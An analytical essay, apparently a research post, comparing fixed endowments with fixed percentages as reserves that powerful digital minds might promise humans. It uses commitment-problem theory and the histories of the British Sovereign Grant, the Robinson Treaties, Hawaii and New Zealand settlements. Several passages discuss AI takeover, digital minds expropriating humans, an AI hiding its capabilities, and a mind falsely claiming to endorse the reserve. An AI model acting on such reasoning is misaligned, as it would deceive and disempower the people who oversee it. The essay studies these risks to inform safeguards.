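One reply is that losing relative power needn't hurt anyone. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, which argues for giving advanced AI systems legal freedoms, distinguishes violent from peaceful human disempowerment. In the peaceful version, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and authority falls, perhaps to a very low level, but humans keep their rights and prosper. The essay draws a more optimistic lesson from the history of the aristocracy than Beren does. Most of the wealth that industrialization created didn't come at landowners' expense, and many landowners grew richer by investing in industry, even as their class lost its dominance.

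Every individual today is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, and most people in well-governed countries don't worry much about it. A retired couple with savings can live comfortably with little influence over the economy that supports them.

The historical evidence is weaker than either side suggests. In the comments on Beren's essay, one reader objects that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replies that this counts only the families that kept their titles and fortunes. That commenter estimates that about 1% of Europeans lived off land rents in the 18th century and that very few of their descendants do now. A third asks for figures on what typically happened to aristocrats during industrialization, which would be more informative than a list of surviving fortunes. Beren notes that the aristocracy's decline was violent in many countries.

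The reply is fairly convincing about status, since people can live well without outranking anyone, but less so about political influence, which people want partly to protect everything else they have. The aristocrats who prospered lived under courts that still enforced their property rights, in societies that still depended on human workers, officials and soldiers. If digital minds enforced human property rights just as reliably, a fixed endowment of land and energy could keep people comfortable even after their share of world wealth had fallen to a billionth. But if digital minds might one day seize the reserve, holding 0.01% of world wealth instead would make humans only slightly harder to overpower.

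## Would digital minds keep the promise once they are stronger?

Digital minds could take the reserve away without a war. If they held most of the votes, they could tax it, narrow the base it is calculated from or stop paying, and humans might have to accept that. The two sides would probably agree on a reserve while humans still owned most things and digital minds needed their cooperation. Digital minds would then have to honour the agreement long after neither was true.

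### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

A commitment problem arises when a party can't credibly promise to honour a deal after it has grown stronger. In the standard account, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when fighting destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers is that no court can make a rising state keep its agreements with a declining one. Once the rising state is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining state will do better to give in than to fight. The declining state may therefore attack early because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect to be invaded later.

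In Fearon's model, both states understand each other's motives perfectly and would like to avoid the losses of war. Neither lies or later changes its aims. Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War, whose growing power alarmed Germany and Austria. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once stronger it would have had good reason to push harder there, and Austria would have had to go along. The promise would therefore not have been worth making.

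*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that deals to divide resources fail when power shifts a lot in a short time. Let d be the fraction of all resources that war would destroy, and let D be the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side prefers to fight at once whenever D(1 − d) is larger than d. Suppose humans would have a 50% chance of winning a conflict with digital minds today and a 10% chance later, and war would destroy 10% of all resources. Then D(1 − d) is 0.36 and d is 0.1, so humans would prefer to fight today.

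1. If humans fight today, they can expect half of the remaining 90%, which is 45%.
2. If they wait, digital minds could expect 81% from a war (90% of 90%). They will demand that much, which leaves humans 19%.
3. A permanent equal split would be better than war today for both sides. But nobody could rely on digital minds to settle for 50% once they could get 81%.

War might also destroy much less in a digital economy. Bostrom and Shulman point out that massacring a human population ruins a country's production, but an attacker who hacks or replaces digital workers can leave the hardware intact and keep the output. If the fraction destroyed, d, were only 1%, a shift of just over one percentage point in the odds of winning would be enough to break the deal.

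Humans who expected to lose their reserve could try to stop digital minds from becoming more capable, even if they did not start a war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this choice. In the model, humans halt AI development if they expect the next agreement to be worse for them than the present one, even when some other agreement would make both sides better off. This gives a capable AI a reason to appear weaker than it is, even if it means well. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) argues that commitment problems and information failures are especially likely between humans and AI, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

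### The prize for cancelling the reserve

Digital minds that broke a promise to reserve a fraction f of output Y for humans would gain fY a year, which grows with the economy, whereas breaking a promise of a fixed endowment E would always gain them E. Self-interested digital minds would keep either promise as long as they would lose more than they gained by breaking it.

War costs a fixed amount in Fearon's model, but in most of Powell's examples it destroys a fraction of the total. The table applies both assumptions to the running example, with amounts in multiples of today's world output.

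| World output | Prize for cancelling the 0.01% fraction | Prize for cancelling the endowment | Cost of breaking the deal, if fixed at 10 | Cost, if 0.1% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 |

If breaking the deal has a fixed cost, the endowment is always safe, but the fraction becomes worth cancelling once output passes 100,000 times today's level. If the cost is 0.1% of output, the fraction is always safe, and the endowment becomes safe once output passes 1,000 times today's level. Under either assumption, once output passes 10,000 times today's level, digital minds would gain less by taking the endowment than by taking the fraction. Growth therefore always makes an endowment less tempting relative to a fraction, but it makes the fraction itself more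 dangerous only if the cost of breaking the deal grows more slowly than the economy.

Some deterrents to breaking the promise would probably grow with digital minds' wealth. If seizing human property made digital minds afraid for their own, the damage to trade and investment could be proportional to everything they owned. The expected loss from a small risk that the plotters would fail and lose all their wealth could also be proportional to that wealth. But human weapons and human labour would matter less and less as the machine economy grew.

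Mohseni expects the losses that humans can impose on AI to shrink relative to its output. In his model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them at most the share of output it would lose without their cooperation, plus the share they could make it lose in a conflict. If these are 5% and 1%, humans can keep up to 6%, falling to 1% once the AI no longer needs them. To protect a 0.01% share, humans would have to remain able indefinitely to make the AI lose 0.01% of its potential output. To protect the fixed endowment in an economy a million times larger than today's, they would need to threaten only 0.0001%.

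Whether digital minds weigh gains as amounts or as proportions matters only when they weigh resources against something else, such as concern for humans or reluctance to break their word. Suppose this reluctance has a fixed strength. For a mind that weighs amounts, cancelling the humans' fixed fraction becomes a thousand times more attractive when the economy grows a thousandfold, and eventually the gain outweighs the reluctance. A mind that weighs proportions sees the same 0.01% gain however large the economy gets. Cancelling a fixed endowment never becomes more attractive to either kind of mind, and for one that weighs proportions it soon becomes hardly worth considering.

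Mohseni's formula compares the two promises by the alignment they require, meaning the weight α that an AI gives to human well-being, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own output. If the reserve benefits humans by b, the AI will willingly keep it only if α is at least prize/(prize + b), where the prize is what the AI would gain by taking the reserve. Suppose human well-being has levelled off, so that b is the same under both promises, and b counts for as much as today's world output. The endowment then requires an α of 50% at any size of economy. The fraction requires 99% when the economy is a million times today's size and 99.999% when it is a billion times. The exact percentages depend on the choice of units, as Mohseni warns. But if an AI's appetite for resources never levels off, keeping a fraction eventually requires nearly perfect alignment, unlike keeping an endowment.

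### Pressure from the human side

Humans might be the ones who want to renegotiate an endowment. In an economy a million times larger than today's, they would receive only a hundredth of what the fraction would have given them. Doubling their payment would take only another 0.0001% from digital minds, so refusing would look stingy. People born long after the agreement might also feel that their ancestors had settled for far too little, especially if the endowment was the Earth. Bostrom and Shulman argue that existing territorial and property arrangements can't provide a stable framework, because nearly all future resources and populations will be in space.

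Asking for more would be risky, because humans would have very little to bargain with. Once the terms were open, digital minds could propose a smaller reserve. A cautious population might therefore leave the endowment alone. But several billion people seldom act together, and one popular movement or a few violent groups could be enough to give digital minds an excuse to renegotiate.

A fraction mostly avoids this problem because humans' income grows along with everyone else's. It could therefore be the more stable rule if what digital minds would lose by breaking the deal grows with the economy, or if they judge gains in proportion to what they already have. In either case, growth gives neither side a new reason to reopen the deal. If the loss is fixed and digital minds judge gains by their absolute size, they will be steadily more tempted to cancel the fraction, and an endowment is probably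 safer despite human complaints.

### Does a low price protect humans?

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare the Earth simply because the Solar System is so large, just as a billionaire wouldn't give you $77 simply because he is rich. He also rejects the idea that humans could buy sunlight through trade. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the law assumes that both will go on existing, and it doesn't show that the weaker side's work is worth more than the land or sunlight it uses. After cars arrived, for example, some horses' work was no longer worth the hay they ate.

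The alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely accepts that a completely indifferent AI might kill everyone, but he thinks such indifference is unlikely. He was responding to *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Like Greenblatt, he concludes that even slight concern for humans could save them, though he adds that a slight preference against them could matter just as much. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would spend far more on goals such as preserving the environment or helping aliens.

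Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He worries less about AI systems being indifferent to humans than about them fighting one another, since a few days' head start or some extra resources could then decide which side wins.

Soares replies that slight concern may not take the form humans want. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But people trying to preserve a natural environment might also want to end the suffering of its wild animals, and might change it deeply in the process. An AI that preserved humanity in the same way could produce an improved imitation of it, which Soares would still count as killing us. Christiano answers that people who wanted to help a weaker species, and found that it hated the help, would normally try something else.

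Yudkowsky is right that the small size of a reserve would not by itself give digital minds a reason to keep it. It is much harder to say whether they would have the small amount of concern that Christiano describes, because humans are the only example anyone can study. The comparison with the billionaire is also incomplete. Yudkowsky notes that a man who spent his $170 billion on random $77 requests would run out before he had granted three billion of them. One reply, in the comments on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay which argues that slight concern would keep humans alive with a tiny share, is that humanity is a single, conspicuous case that AI systems could easily provide for. Digital minds would also have promised to keep the reserve, unlike a billionaire whom a stranger asks for money. Another commenter calls the outcome the essay describes a very fragile equilibrium,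 because a little less concern would mean extinction and a little more would mean sharing real power.

Slight concern for humans would protect a small fixed endowment much better than a fixed percentage. If digital minds were willing to spend a trillionth of their resources on humans, that would cover the sunlight that reaches Earth once they used the output of about 450 Suns, and an endowment equal to today's world output once the economy had grown a trillionfold. It would never cover a 0.01% share, which is 100 million times larger.

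### Upheavals at digital speed

Digital minds could keep their promise for what seems to them a very long time but is a short time for humans. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations continue at their historical rate, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to reach old age. Suppose a society expropriates some group once every 200 subjective years and its members think 1,000 times faster than humans. Humans would then see an expropriation every 73 days, or 400 in an 80-year life.

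If each of the 400 events had a 99% chance of sparing the human reserve, the reserve would have less than a 2% chance of surviving them all. For a 90% chance of lasting 80 years, the risk from each event would have to be below about one in 3,800. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

The illustration assumes that political trouble speeds up along with thought. Arguments, alliances and new ideologies might, but a failed harvest or a long sea voyage would take just as long. Some causes of upheaval, such as a king dying without an heir, might disappear if rulers didn't age. But the risk may not stay constant. Bryan Caplan, writing on the economics site Econlib in 2016, expects human-like emulations to develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations, which would make conflict with humans more likely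 over time. At 1,000 times human speed, a 25-year generation would take about nine days.

Rapid political change especially threatens a reserve that someone has to pay, whether it is a fraction of output or an endowment of goods. In the illustration, five upheavals would occur between one yearly payment and the next, and each new regime could decline to continue the payments. Land that humans already occupied would be safer, because a new regime would have to act to take it.

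### Shared property law

One proposed safeguard is to put humans and digital minds under the same property law. In Mohseni's summary of Robin Hanson's view, a law that all parties accept matters most, and humans could then live on retirement income from what they own. Digital minds would only have to value the courts that protected their own savings, whether or not they liked humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar case for giving AI systems legal ownership of the software and computing power they need to exist. Violent takeover would then be a risky way to get what they already had, and the law would protect them from each other as well as from humans.

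Caplan objects that in Hanson's version, humans would be a small minority holding most of the wealth and contributing nothing to the economy. If emulations are psychologically like people, Caplan thinks they will probably do terrible things to the first humans they meet. If AI systems are more like robots, he expects humans to stay in charge. His objection is weaker against a small reserve, because digital minds would gain much less by taking 0.01% of resources than by taking nearly everything.

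Mohseni raises a more basic objection. If the law still binds digital minds after humans have lost all leverage, someone must be enforcing it, and humans then depend on whether that enforcer cares about them. Digital minds might also find that they could take humans' property without endangering themselves. If everyone could see that the seizures applied only to biological humans, digital minds might feel that their own savings were as safe as before.

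*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) gives one reason digital minds might be slower to discard such protections. In its model, even an AI that wants only to make paperclips refuses to build another AI that specialises in gaining power, because the specialist would take the paperclip maker's resources too. Minds with that fear would want rules that protect the weak. But the result requires that an AI can gain power only by building a separate specialist with different goals. It fails if the AI can improve itself or make copies that share its goals.

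Property law generally protects an endowment better than a yearly fraction of output, provided that humans own the endowment outright. A yearly fraction works like a tax, and legislatures often change tax rates without casting doubt on property rights. To take land or shares from humans, digital minds would have to weaken rules that they rely on themselves.

### AI enforcers

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems could enforce agreements permanently. They call such systems "treaty bots". Because software can be copied exactly, the same commitment to protecting a minority could last indefinitely. For many purposes, a treaty bot would need to be at least as intelligent as a human. Two parties that distrust each other could get one in either of two ways:

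- They could build it together. This fails if one party can't detect weaknesses that the other has secretly added.
- The less skilled party could design it and the more skilled party could inspect it. This fails if the less skilled party can't design one that is capable enough.

Both methods work best early, because humans would eventually be the less skilled party. Mohseni also recommends creating commitment devices while humans can still halt the transition to independent AI, since terms set later will reflect the AI's greater power.

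In a comment on Soares's essay, Carl Shulman argues that enforcement need not take many resources, since providing several superintelligent AI police officers for every human would take little compared with keeping the human alive.

A small reserve is also fairly easy to defend against individual cheats. In another of Mohseni's models, honest AI systems leave humans a share of their resources, while cheats keep everything and so grow faster. Cheats spread unless the chance of catching one, multiplied by the fraction of its resources that the police confiscate, is at least as large as the human share. If the police confiscate everything, they need to catch only one cheat in 10,000 to protect a 0.01% reserve, but one in ten to protect a 10% reserve. Under a fixed endowment, the proportion of cheats they need to catch keeps falling as the economy grows.

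The police might also be AI systems, and some of them might cheat. Suppose honest police catch half of all cheats and cheating police catch none. A 10% reserve then collapses once cheats make up 80% of the population, while a 0.01% reserve can survive until they make up 99.98%. These figures are encouraging, but they apply only when cheats act separately to avoid paying, not when most digital minds decide together to end the reserve.

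An enforcer that nobody can overrule would also enforce any mistakes in the agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI commitments can prevent recourse when the stakes are high and make extortion and brinkmanship easier. A treaty bot might keep delivering a fixed sum of money that could no longer buy food, or keep calculating a percentage from a base that no longer included most of the economy.

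Treaty bots suit an endowment of territory best, because they would only have to guard a boundary. To enforce a fraction, they would have to measure the whole economy, including what happens inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman describe how a digital inspector could do this without exposing private information. It would examine everything, report whether anyone had broken the rules, and then erase its memories of the rest. This would make a fraction enforceable, but digital minds would have to accept far more surveillance than a border would require.

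### Minds that endorse the arrangement

Enforcement would matter less if digital minds thought the reserve was right. Bostrom and Shulman propose creating minds that are likely to approve of having been created, and whose preferences don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. They would apply the condition about preferences more strictly to powerful minds. They deny that it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives, though some ways of doing it may be wrong.

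Designing digital minds to care about humans could fail as a safeguard because the design could later be changed. A digital mind might edit its own goals, or its employer might sell a version that no longer cared about humans. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved copies of a mind could approve or veto changes to it, which would help if the saved copies were secure. It would also be hard to tell whether the design had worked, since a mind that opposed the reserve would have good reason to say it approved.

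Digital minds could keep either kind of promise because they want to. A designer could create minds that, like religious people who tithe, want to spend a fixed percentage of their wealth on humans even as they grow richer. Or the minds could want to leave a fixed quantity alone, such as the Earth. If the design succeeded only partly, and the minds cared about humans slightly but always wanted more resources, the fixed quantity would be more likely to survive than the percentage.

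### Direct control of capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing wealth after machines can do all the work. They rank them by how much control people would have over the capital that produces their income:

- Under a basic income, people can vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the owners of capital.
- Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state is itself a shareholder and receives dividends even if a company moves abroad.
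- Under universal basic capital, each person owns assets and can vote as a shareholder.
- At the far end, each person could also have a device for directing, shutting down or even destroying particular machines.

Trammell and Ho compare the last option to a strike, in which workers switch off their labour. They acknowledge that it would carry immense risks if done badly. They also don't think that control is strictly necessary. Developed countries already support many people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. If one rich citizen cheats on taxes, the others' taxes pay for a legal system that punishes the cheat. But such an equilibrium could break down after a shock, or if the wealthy renegotiated it among themselves. If the wealthy were digital minds, they might exclude humans from that renegotiation.

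Digital minds would lose more by cancelling the reserve if humans controlled some capital, and this favours a fixed percentage. If humans could always switch off 1% of the world's machines, the loss they could inflict would grow with the economy and could continue to protect a 0.01% share. If they could switch off only a fixed set of machines, the threat would soon be trivial, though it might still protect an endowment of similar size. To maintain the 1%, digital minds would have to keep giving humans control of new machines as the economy grew. Fearon describes a precedent in European diplomacy, where states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack before it was too late.

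Owning capital on paper may give people much less control than it seems to. Managers usually know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and someone with tiny stakes in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers would widen this gap in knowledge. New firms that needed little outside money could also grow without selling shares to humans. A physical switch that destroys the machines avoids some of these problems, but a person who took one minute to decide whether to use it would give a mind running 1,000 times faster the equivalent of nearly 17 hours to respond. Using the switch would also destroy the owner's income, so digital minds might not believe the threat.

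Spreading control widely can also weaken people's bargaining position. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical human groups, it can play them off against each other until each receives only what it would have had without a deal. If billions of people controlled interchangeable machines, digital minds could bargain separately with whoever asked for least. People would keep their leverage only if they acted together, or if a small group controlled something essential. In the second case, everyone else's share would depend on how that group chose to treat them.

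## How have promises of fixed sums and fixed percentages lasted?

Governments have made both kinds of promise to human minorities, and some of those promises are old enough to show how well they last. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds might reasonably go on supporting humans, noting that people already accept protecting minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The royal example is useful here because the British state has tried both a fixed sum and a percentage. Governments in Canada, Hawaii and New Zealand have made comparable promises to Indigenous peoples, as payment or compensation for land.

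### The British monarchy

In 1760, George III gave up the net income of the Crown Estate, the monarchy's property holdings, in return for a fixed annual payment. Parliament had to adjust this payment, later called the Civil List, repeatedly. It gave Elizabeth II £475,000 a year in 1952 and left the sum unchanged for 20 years, while prices roughly doubled. In 1972, after the Palace asked for more, Parliament raised it to £980,000. Inflation then became so high that a 1975 law let the Treasury top up the payment every year.

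A fixed sum can also turn out too high. In 1990, the government set the Civil List at £7.9 million a year for ten years, assuming that prices would rise by 7.5% a year. They rose about half as fast, and the royal household built up a surplus of around £35 million, so the government froze the payment for another ten years.

Since 2012, the monarchy has instead received a Sovereign Grant, which is a set percentage of the Crown Estate's profit two years earlier. If that would be less than the previous year's grant, the amount stays the same, so the grant can't normally fall. According to the government's *Sovereign Grant Act 2011 guidance*, the percentage began at 15% and rose to 25% in 2017-18. The increase was meant to be temporary, to pay for a £369 million overhaul of Buckingham Palace's wiring, plumbing and heating.

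The Crown Estate also controls the rights to build wind farms on much of the British seabed. In January 2023, it signed agreements with developers, who began paying large fees to keep their options on new sites. Its profit rose from £442.6 million to £1,101 million in a year. The Royal Trustees (2026), who set the percentage, are two government ministers (the Prime Minister and the Chancellor) and the royal official who manages the monarch's finances, known as the Keeper of the Privy Purse. In 2023, their predecessors anticipated the extra profit and cut the percentage from 25% to 12% before any of it entered the formula. The Royal Household's *2026 Sovereign Grant summary* (2026) adds that the King had wanted part of the extra income to serve the wider public good.

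The last column of the table shows what the grant would have been if the trustees had kept 25% and the rule against falls had stayed in force.

| Year of grant | Profit two years earlier | Percentage | Percentage of profit | Grant | Grant if 25% had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | £442.6 million | 12% | £53 million | £86.3 million | £111 million |
| 2025-26 | £1,101 million | 12% | £132.1 million | £132.1 million | £275 million |
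| 2026-27 | £1,149 million | 12% | £137.9 million | £137.9 million | £287 million |
| 2027-28 | £487 million | 20.5% | £99.8 million | £99.9 million | £287 million |

Without the rule against falls, the grant would have dropped by more than a third in 2024-25. A year later it rose by 53%, even though the percentage was less than half what it had been. The trustees had therefore taken away most of the windfall without reducing the household's funding.

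The base then shrank, partly because the Crown Estate held back nearly £1 billion for investment. Business Matters' *Crown Estate banks £1bn war chest as it waits for borrowing powers* (2026) reports that this halved the profit the Estate paid to the Treasury. If all of that money had counted as profit, the grant, at 12%, would have been almost £120 million larger. The Treasury, which pays the grant, supported holding the money back. The wind fees will also mostly end as developers start building, so the trustees expect profits to fall further over the next two years.

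By 2026, the government wanted a lower grant because it had nearly finished paying for the palace, but the rule that the grant could not fall would have kept the payment at £137.9 million. The UK Parliament's *Sovereign Grant Bill* (2026), introduced on 1 September, therefore set the amount for 2027-28 directly and changed the percentage. It also gave the Treasury a duty and a power to set the amount in later years in certain circumstances. The bill became law that autumn. Ministers had planned from the start to end the palace money, so this was hardly a betrayal, but the rule lasted only until the government had a reason to change it.

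Some critics still find the new arrangement too generous. In *Royal financial privileges show that we are not in it together*, Sikka (2026) objects that the grant stays the same when profits fall but rises when they surge. He also calls the £99.9 million grant a 93% increase, while the trustees call it a £38 million cut. Both figures are correct because Sikka compares the grant with the £51.8 million the household received for its ordinary work in 2024-25, while the trustees compare it with a 2026-27 grant that includes money for the palace. Over a longer period, the percentage has served the monarchy well. STV News' *Royal family's core funding to almost double to £100m a year* reports that the 2016-17 grant of £42.8 million would be worth £60.4 million today, so the new grant is about 65% larger in real terms.

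The trustees chose 20.5% by estimating what the household would need and working back to a percentage that would provide it. They expect profits to stay too low to lift the grant before 2032, so it should remain at £99.9 million for five years, which in practice puts the monarchy back on a fixed sum. If prices rise by 2% a year, that sum will lose about 8% of its buying power by 2031-32.

An earlier freeze shows how such losses can build up when a rule against falls protects the grant's cash amount but not what it can buy. The grant stayed at £86.3 million from 2021-22 to 2024-25, while the pandemic also reduced the household's income from visitors. Spending on major palace works fell from £18.5 million in 2018-19 to £8.2 million by 2022-23. The share of the estate in acceptable condition fell from 52.5% in 2020 to 38.7% in 2025.

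### The Robinson Treaties: $4 a year

In 1850, Anishinaabe peoples living north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior signed two treaties with the British Crown, negotiated by William Robinson. They gave up a vast territory for £4,000 in cash and £1,100 a year. Because the yearly sum was small, the Crown promised to increase it if the land ever produced enough for the government to pay more without making a loss. The treaties limited the payment to £1 (then $4) per person a year, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order".

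The government raised the annuity to $4 per person in 1875, after chiefs petitioned for an increase. Canada and Ontario then spent years in court over which of them owed the extra money. Both treated $4 as a ceiling and never raised the annuity again, even though the territory went on to produce large amounts of timber and minerals. At an average inflation rate of 2%, a fixed payment loses about 95% of its value between 1875 and 2024.

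From 1927 to 1951, the Anishinaabe could hardly have sued, because Canadian law made it an offence to raise money for First Nations' legal claims without the government's permission. The Lake Superior group sued in 2001 and the Lake Huron group in 2014.

The governments settled with the 21 Lake Huron First Nations before the case was over. In 2023, Canada and Ontario announced that they would each pay $5 billion for past losses. This left the size of future annuities to be negotiated.

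The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on the remaining issues in July 2024, in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule*. It held unanimously that the Crown had dishonoured its promise and left the Anishinaabe with an "empty shell". The Crown must consider from time to time whether it can afford an increase. If it can, it must decide honourably whether to pay more than $4 and how much more. But the court didn't turn the clause into a percentage or choose an amount. It gave the Crown six months to negotiate with the Lake Superior First Nations. After that, the Crown would have to set an amount, which courts could review.

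The economist Joseph Stiglitz, an expert witness for the Lake Superior First Nations, put their loss at up to $126 billion. In early 2025, Canada and Ontario set the compensation at $3.6 billion, about 3% of that, and the First Nations went back to court. The treaty clause had seemed to promise a share of growth but included no method for measuring it, and much of the gap comes from its words "without incurring loss". The governments wanted to deduct far more of what they had spent on opening up the territory, for example on roads and railways, than the First Nations thought fair.

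### Hawaii's 20%

Hawaii started with a percentage and ended up with a fixed sum. When it became a US state in 1959, the federal government gave it large areas of land that had belonged to the Hawaiian monarchy and government before the monarchy was overthrown in 1893. The state has to hold this land in trust for five purposes, including improving the conditions of Native Hawaiians. In 1978, voters approved an Office of Hawaiian Affairs to manage money for them, and a 1980 law gave the office 20% of all funds from the trust land.

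The law was unclear about which funds counted. Hotels, harbours, hospitals and part of Honolulu's airport stood on trust land, and the state didn't want to hand over a fifth of all their revenue. When the office sued, Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that it had no workable legal standard for settling the dispute, and left the matter to the legislature.

A 1990 law defined more carefully which revenue the 20% applied to, and the state made a back payment of more than $130 million. The next dispute was over revenue from the airport, where duty-free shops earned large sums from tourists. Federal authorities objected to spending airport revenue on anything except airports, and Congress banned further payments from it in 1997. Under the 1990 law, its main provisions were cancelled if they conflicted with federal law, so Hawaii's Supreme Court held in 2001 that the definition was no longer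 valid. The office still had a right to 20%, but there was again no agreed total from which to calculate it.

In 2006, the legislature set the payment at $15.1 million a year until it decided otherwise. It had used the same figure as a stopgap in 1997. A review for the office later counted about $175 million in receipts from trust land in 2015-16, and 20% of that is $35 million. On those figures, Native Hawaiians were getting about 8.6% rather than 20%.

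The fixed sum also lost nearly a third of its buying power between 2006 and 2022. In 2022, the legislature raised it to $21.5 million a year and added a one-time payment of $64 million. Matching US consumer price inflation since 2006 would have required about $21.9 million a year. The increase therefore made up for most of the inflation but did nothing to restore the 20% share, and the new amount was also fixed in dollars.

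The state has also paid in land. In 2012, it settled claims going back to 1978 by transferring land on Honolulu's waterfront to the office. The state valued the land at about $200 million, but state law banned housing there, and the office has repeatedly asked lawmakers to lift the ban so that it could earn more from the site. Land protects its owner from inflation, but its value can still depend on rules that the giver makes.

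### New Zealand's relativity clauses

The most successful of the four percentages comes from New Zealand, which in the 1990s started compensating Māori tribes for historical breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The government proposed to spend no more than NZ$1 billion in total. Waikato-Tainui settled in 1995 and Ngāi Tahu in 1997, each for NZ$170 million. Both worried that tribes that settled later might get better terms if the government abandoned its limit, and the percentage began as protection against that.

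Their agreements therefore included "relativity clauses". If the total value of all settlements passed NZ$1 billion in 1994 money, the Crown would top up the two tribes' compensation to keep their shares of the total constant, at 17% for Waikato-Tainui and about 16% for Ngāi Tahu. The government soon dropped its limit, and the total passed the threshold in 2012. The Crown then paid each tribe about NZ$70 million. In 2017, it paid another NZ$190 million to Waikato-Tainui and NZ$180 million to Ngāi Tahu. In cash terms, the top-ups came to more than the original settlements.

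The tribes and the Crown disagreed about what belonged in the total, and took some of these disagreements to arbitration. Much could depend on definitions, such as the rate used to convert later payments into 1994 money. If a tribe received NZ$100 million in 2012, that would count as NZ$70 million at 2% a year, but only NZ$35 million at 6%. The choice of rate could decide whether the total has reached the threshold.

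The parties also have to decide whether top-ups count toward the total. Together, the two tribes are entitled to about 33% of it. If the Crown gives another tribe NZ$100 and top-ups don't count, it owes the first two tribes another NZ$33. If they do count, each top-up raises the total and so requires a further top-up, and the Crown owes about NZ$49. Either way, every settlement with a new tribe becomes more expensive. This gives the Crown a reason to offer later tribes less, or to offer them things that don't count, such as an apology or a role in managing a river.

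Despite these incentives, the Crown paid. It had agreed to a precise percentage, a threshold and a way to settle disputes, and the total grew because of its own decisions. The clauses also promised the tribes 17% and 16% of the settlement total, and a promise of the same shares of the country's income would have been much more tempting to break.

### How the two kinds of promise failed

Inflation eroded the fixed sums, such as the Robinson annuity and Hawaii's $15.1 million, without anyone having to break a promise or announce a cut. Governments could leave the sums unchanged, while the recipients had to notice the loss, organize and demand more. How long this took depended a great deal on the recipients' influence. The Palace got its fixed sum doubled after 20 years, but the Anishinaabe waited 149 years from their only increase to the Supreme Court's ruling.

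Reducing a percentage took a visible decision or an argument about the base. The British trustees published a report explaining the cut to 12%, and Hawaii's legislature had to pass a law before it could pay a flat sum. Such decisions give recipients something definite to oppose. But in all three cases the government had a lot of control over the base, since it could decide how much profit the Crown Estate kept, which Hawaiian receipts counted, or how much to offer the next tribe.

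Governments cut or contest percentages, but a percentage that a government only partly honours may still be worth more than a fixed sum that it pays in full every year. In Britain and New Zealand, the recipients ended up with much more money than the original sums would have given them. Even in Hawaii, the 20% right gave Native Hawaiians grounds for back payments, land and a higher yearly sum. The Anishinaabe's growth clause had a similar effect, though extremely late.

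The British case is less encouraging for a reserve that relies on enormous growth. When profits grew about 2.5-fold, the trustees cut the percentage by slightly more than half. If digital minds did the same to a 0.01% fraction every time the economy grew by that factor, they would have made about ten cuts by the time output reached 10,000 times today's, and the fraction would pay each person around $9 a year instead of $15,400. One temporary windfall is very weak evidence for a rule like this, especially since the trustees raised the percentage again when profits fell. But both times they were aiming for a sum that met the household's needs. If digital minds took the same approach, a percentage would give humans little protection against being left far behind, though it might still keep them comfortable.

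The failures of these fixed sums are weaker evidence against some fixed endowments than others. The Civil List, the $4 annuity and the $15.1 million were all amounts of money that didn't adjust automatically for prices. A guaranteed quantity of food or energy wouldn't have lost value through inflation in the same way. A sum linked to prices would have kept its value much better, though even an inflation-adjusted $4 annuity would have given the Anishinaabe almost none of the territory's growth.

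### How far the comparison goes

Four cases can't establish how often promises fail, and these four are unusually well documented partly because people fought over them. A payment honoured without complaint for 200 years would have produced few reports and no Supreme Court ruling. The selection is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out some of the worst-treated groups, who never had a written guarantee to enforce. The recipients also differ in influence, since the British monarchy has a representative among the three trustees who set its percentage, while the Anishinaabe had no comparable say over their payments.

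The economies involved also changed far more slowly than one run by digital minds might. Crown Estate profits grew 2.5-fold in a year, and the trustees rewrote the formula in response, but profits soon fell back. None of the governments had to decide whether to keep paying a fixed share that had grown a millionfold, and none had recipients whose work had become worthless to the entire economy.

All the parties to these promises were human, and most of the weaker ones could eventually use courts that the stronger side obeyed. Canadian judges could order the government to act because officials, voters and police accept court rulings. Once digital minds are stronger than humans, they might have no such reason to obey a human court, and they might run the courts themselves. Even between humans, access to the courts was unreliable. Canada obstructed First Nations' claims for 24 years, and Hawaii's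 court sent the dispute over the 20% back to the legislature that owed the money.

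## Is there a better rule than either?

The British trustees set their latest percentage by working out what the royal household needed, while the Anishinaabe argued from what their land had produced. Which starting point suits a human reserve depends on how quickly extra resources stop benefiting humans and digital minds, and on how one weighs the benefits to each. Shulman and Bostrom don't derive their 0.01% from either, but calculus shows which assumptions lead to a fixed endowment, a fixed fraction, or something in between. The four results below are original calculations, not findings from the literature.

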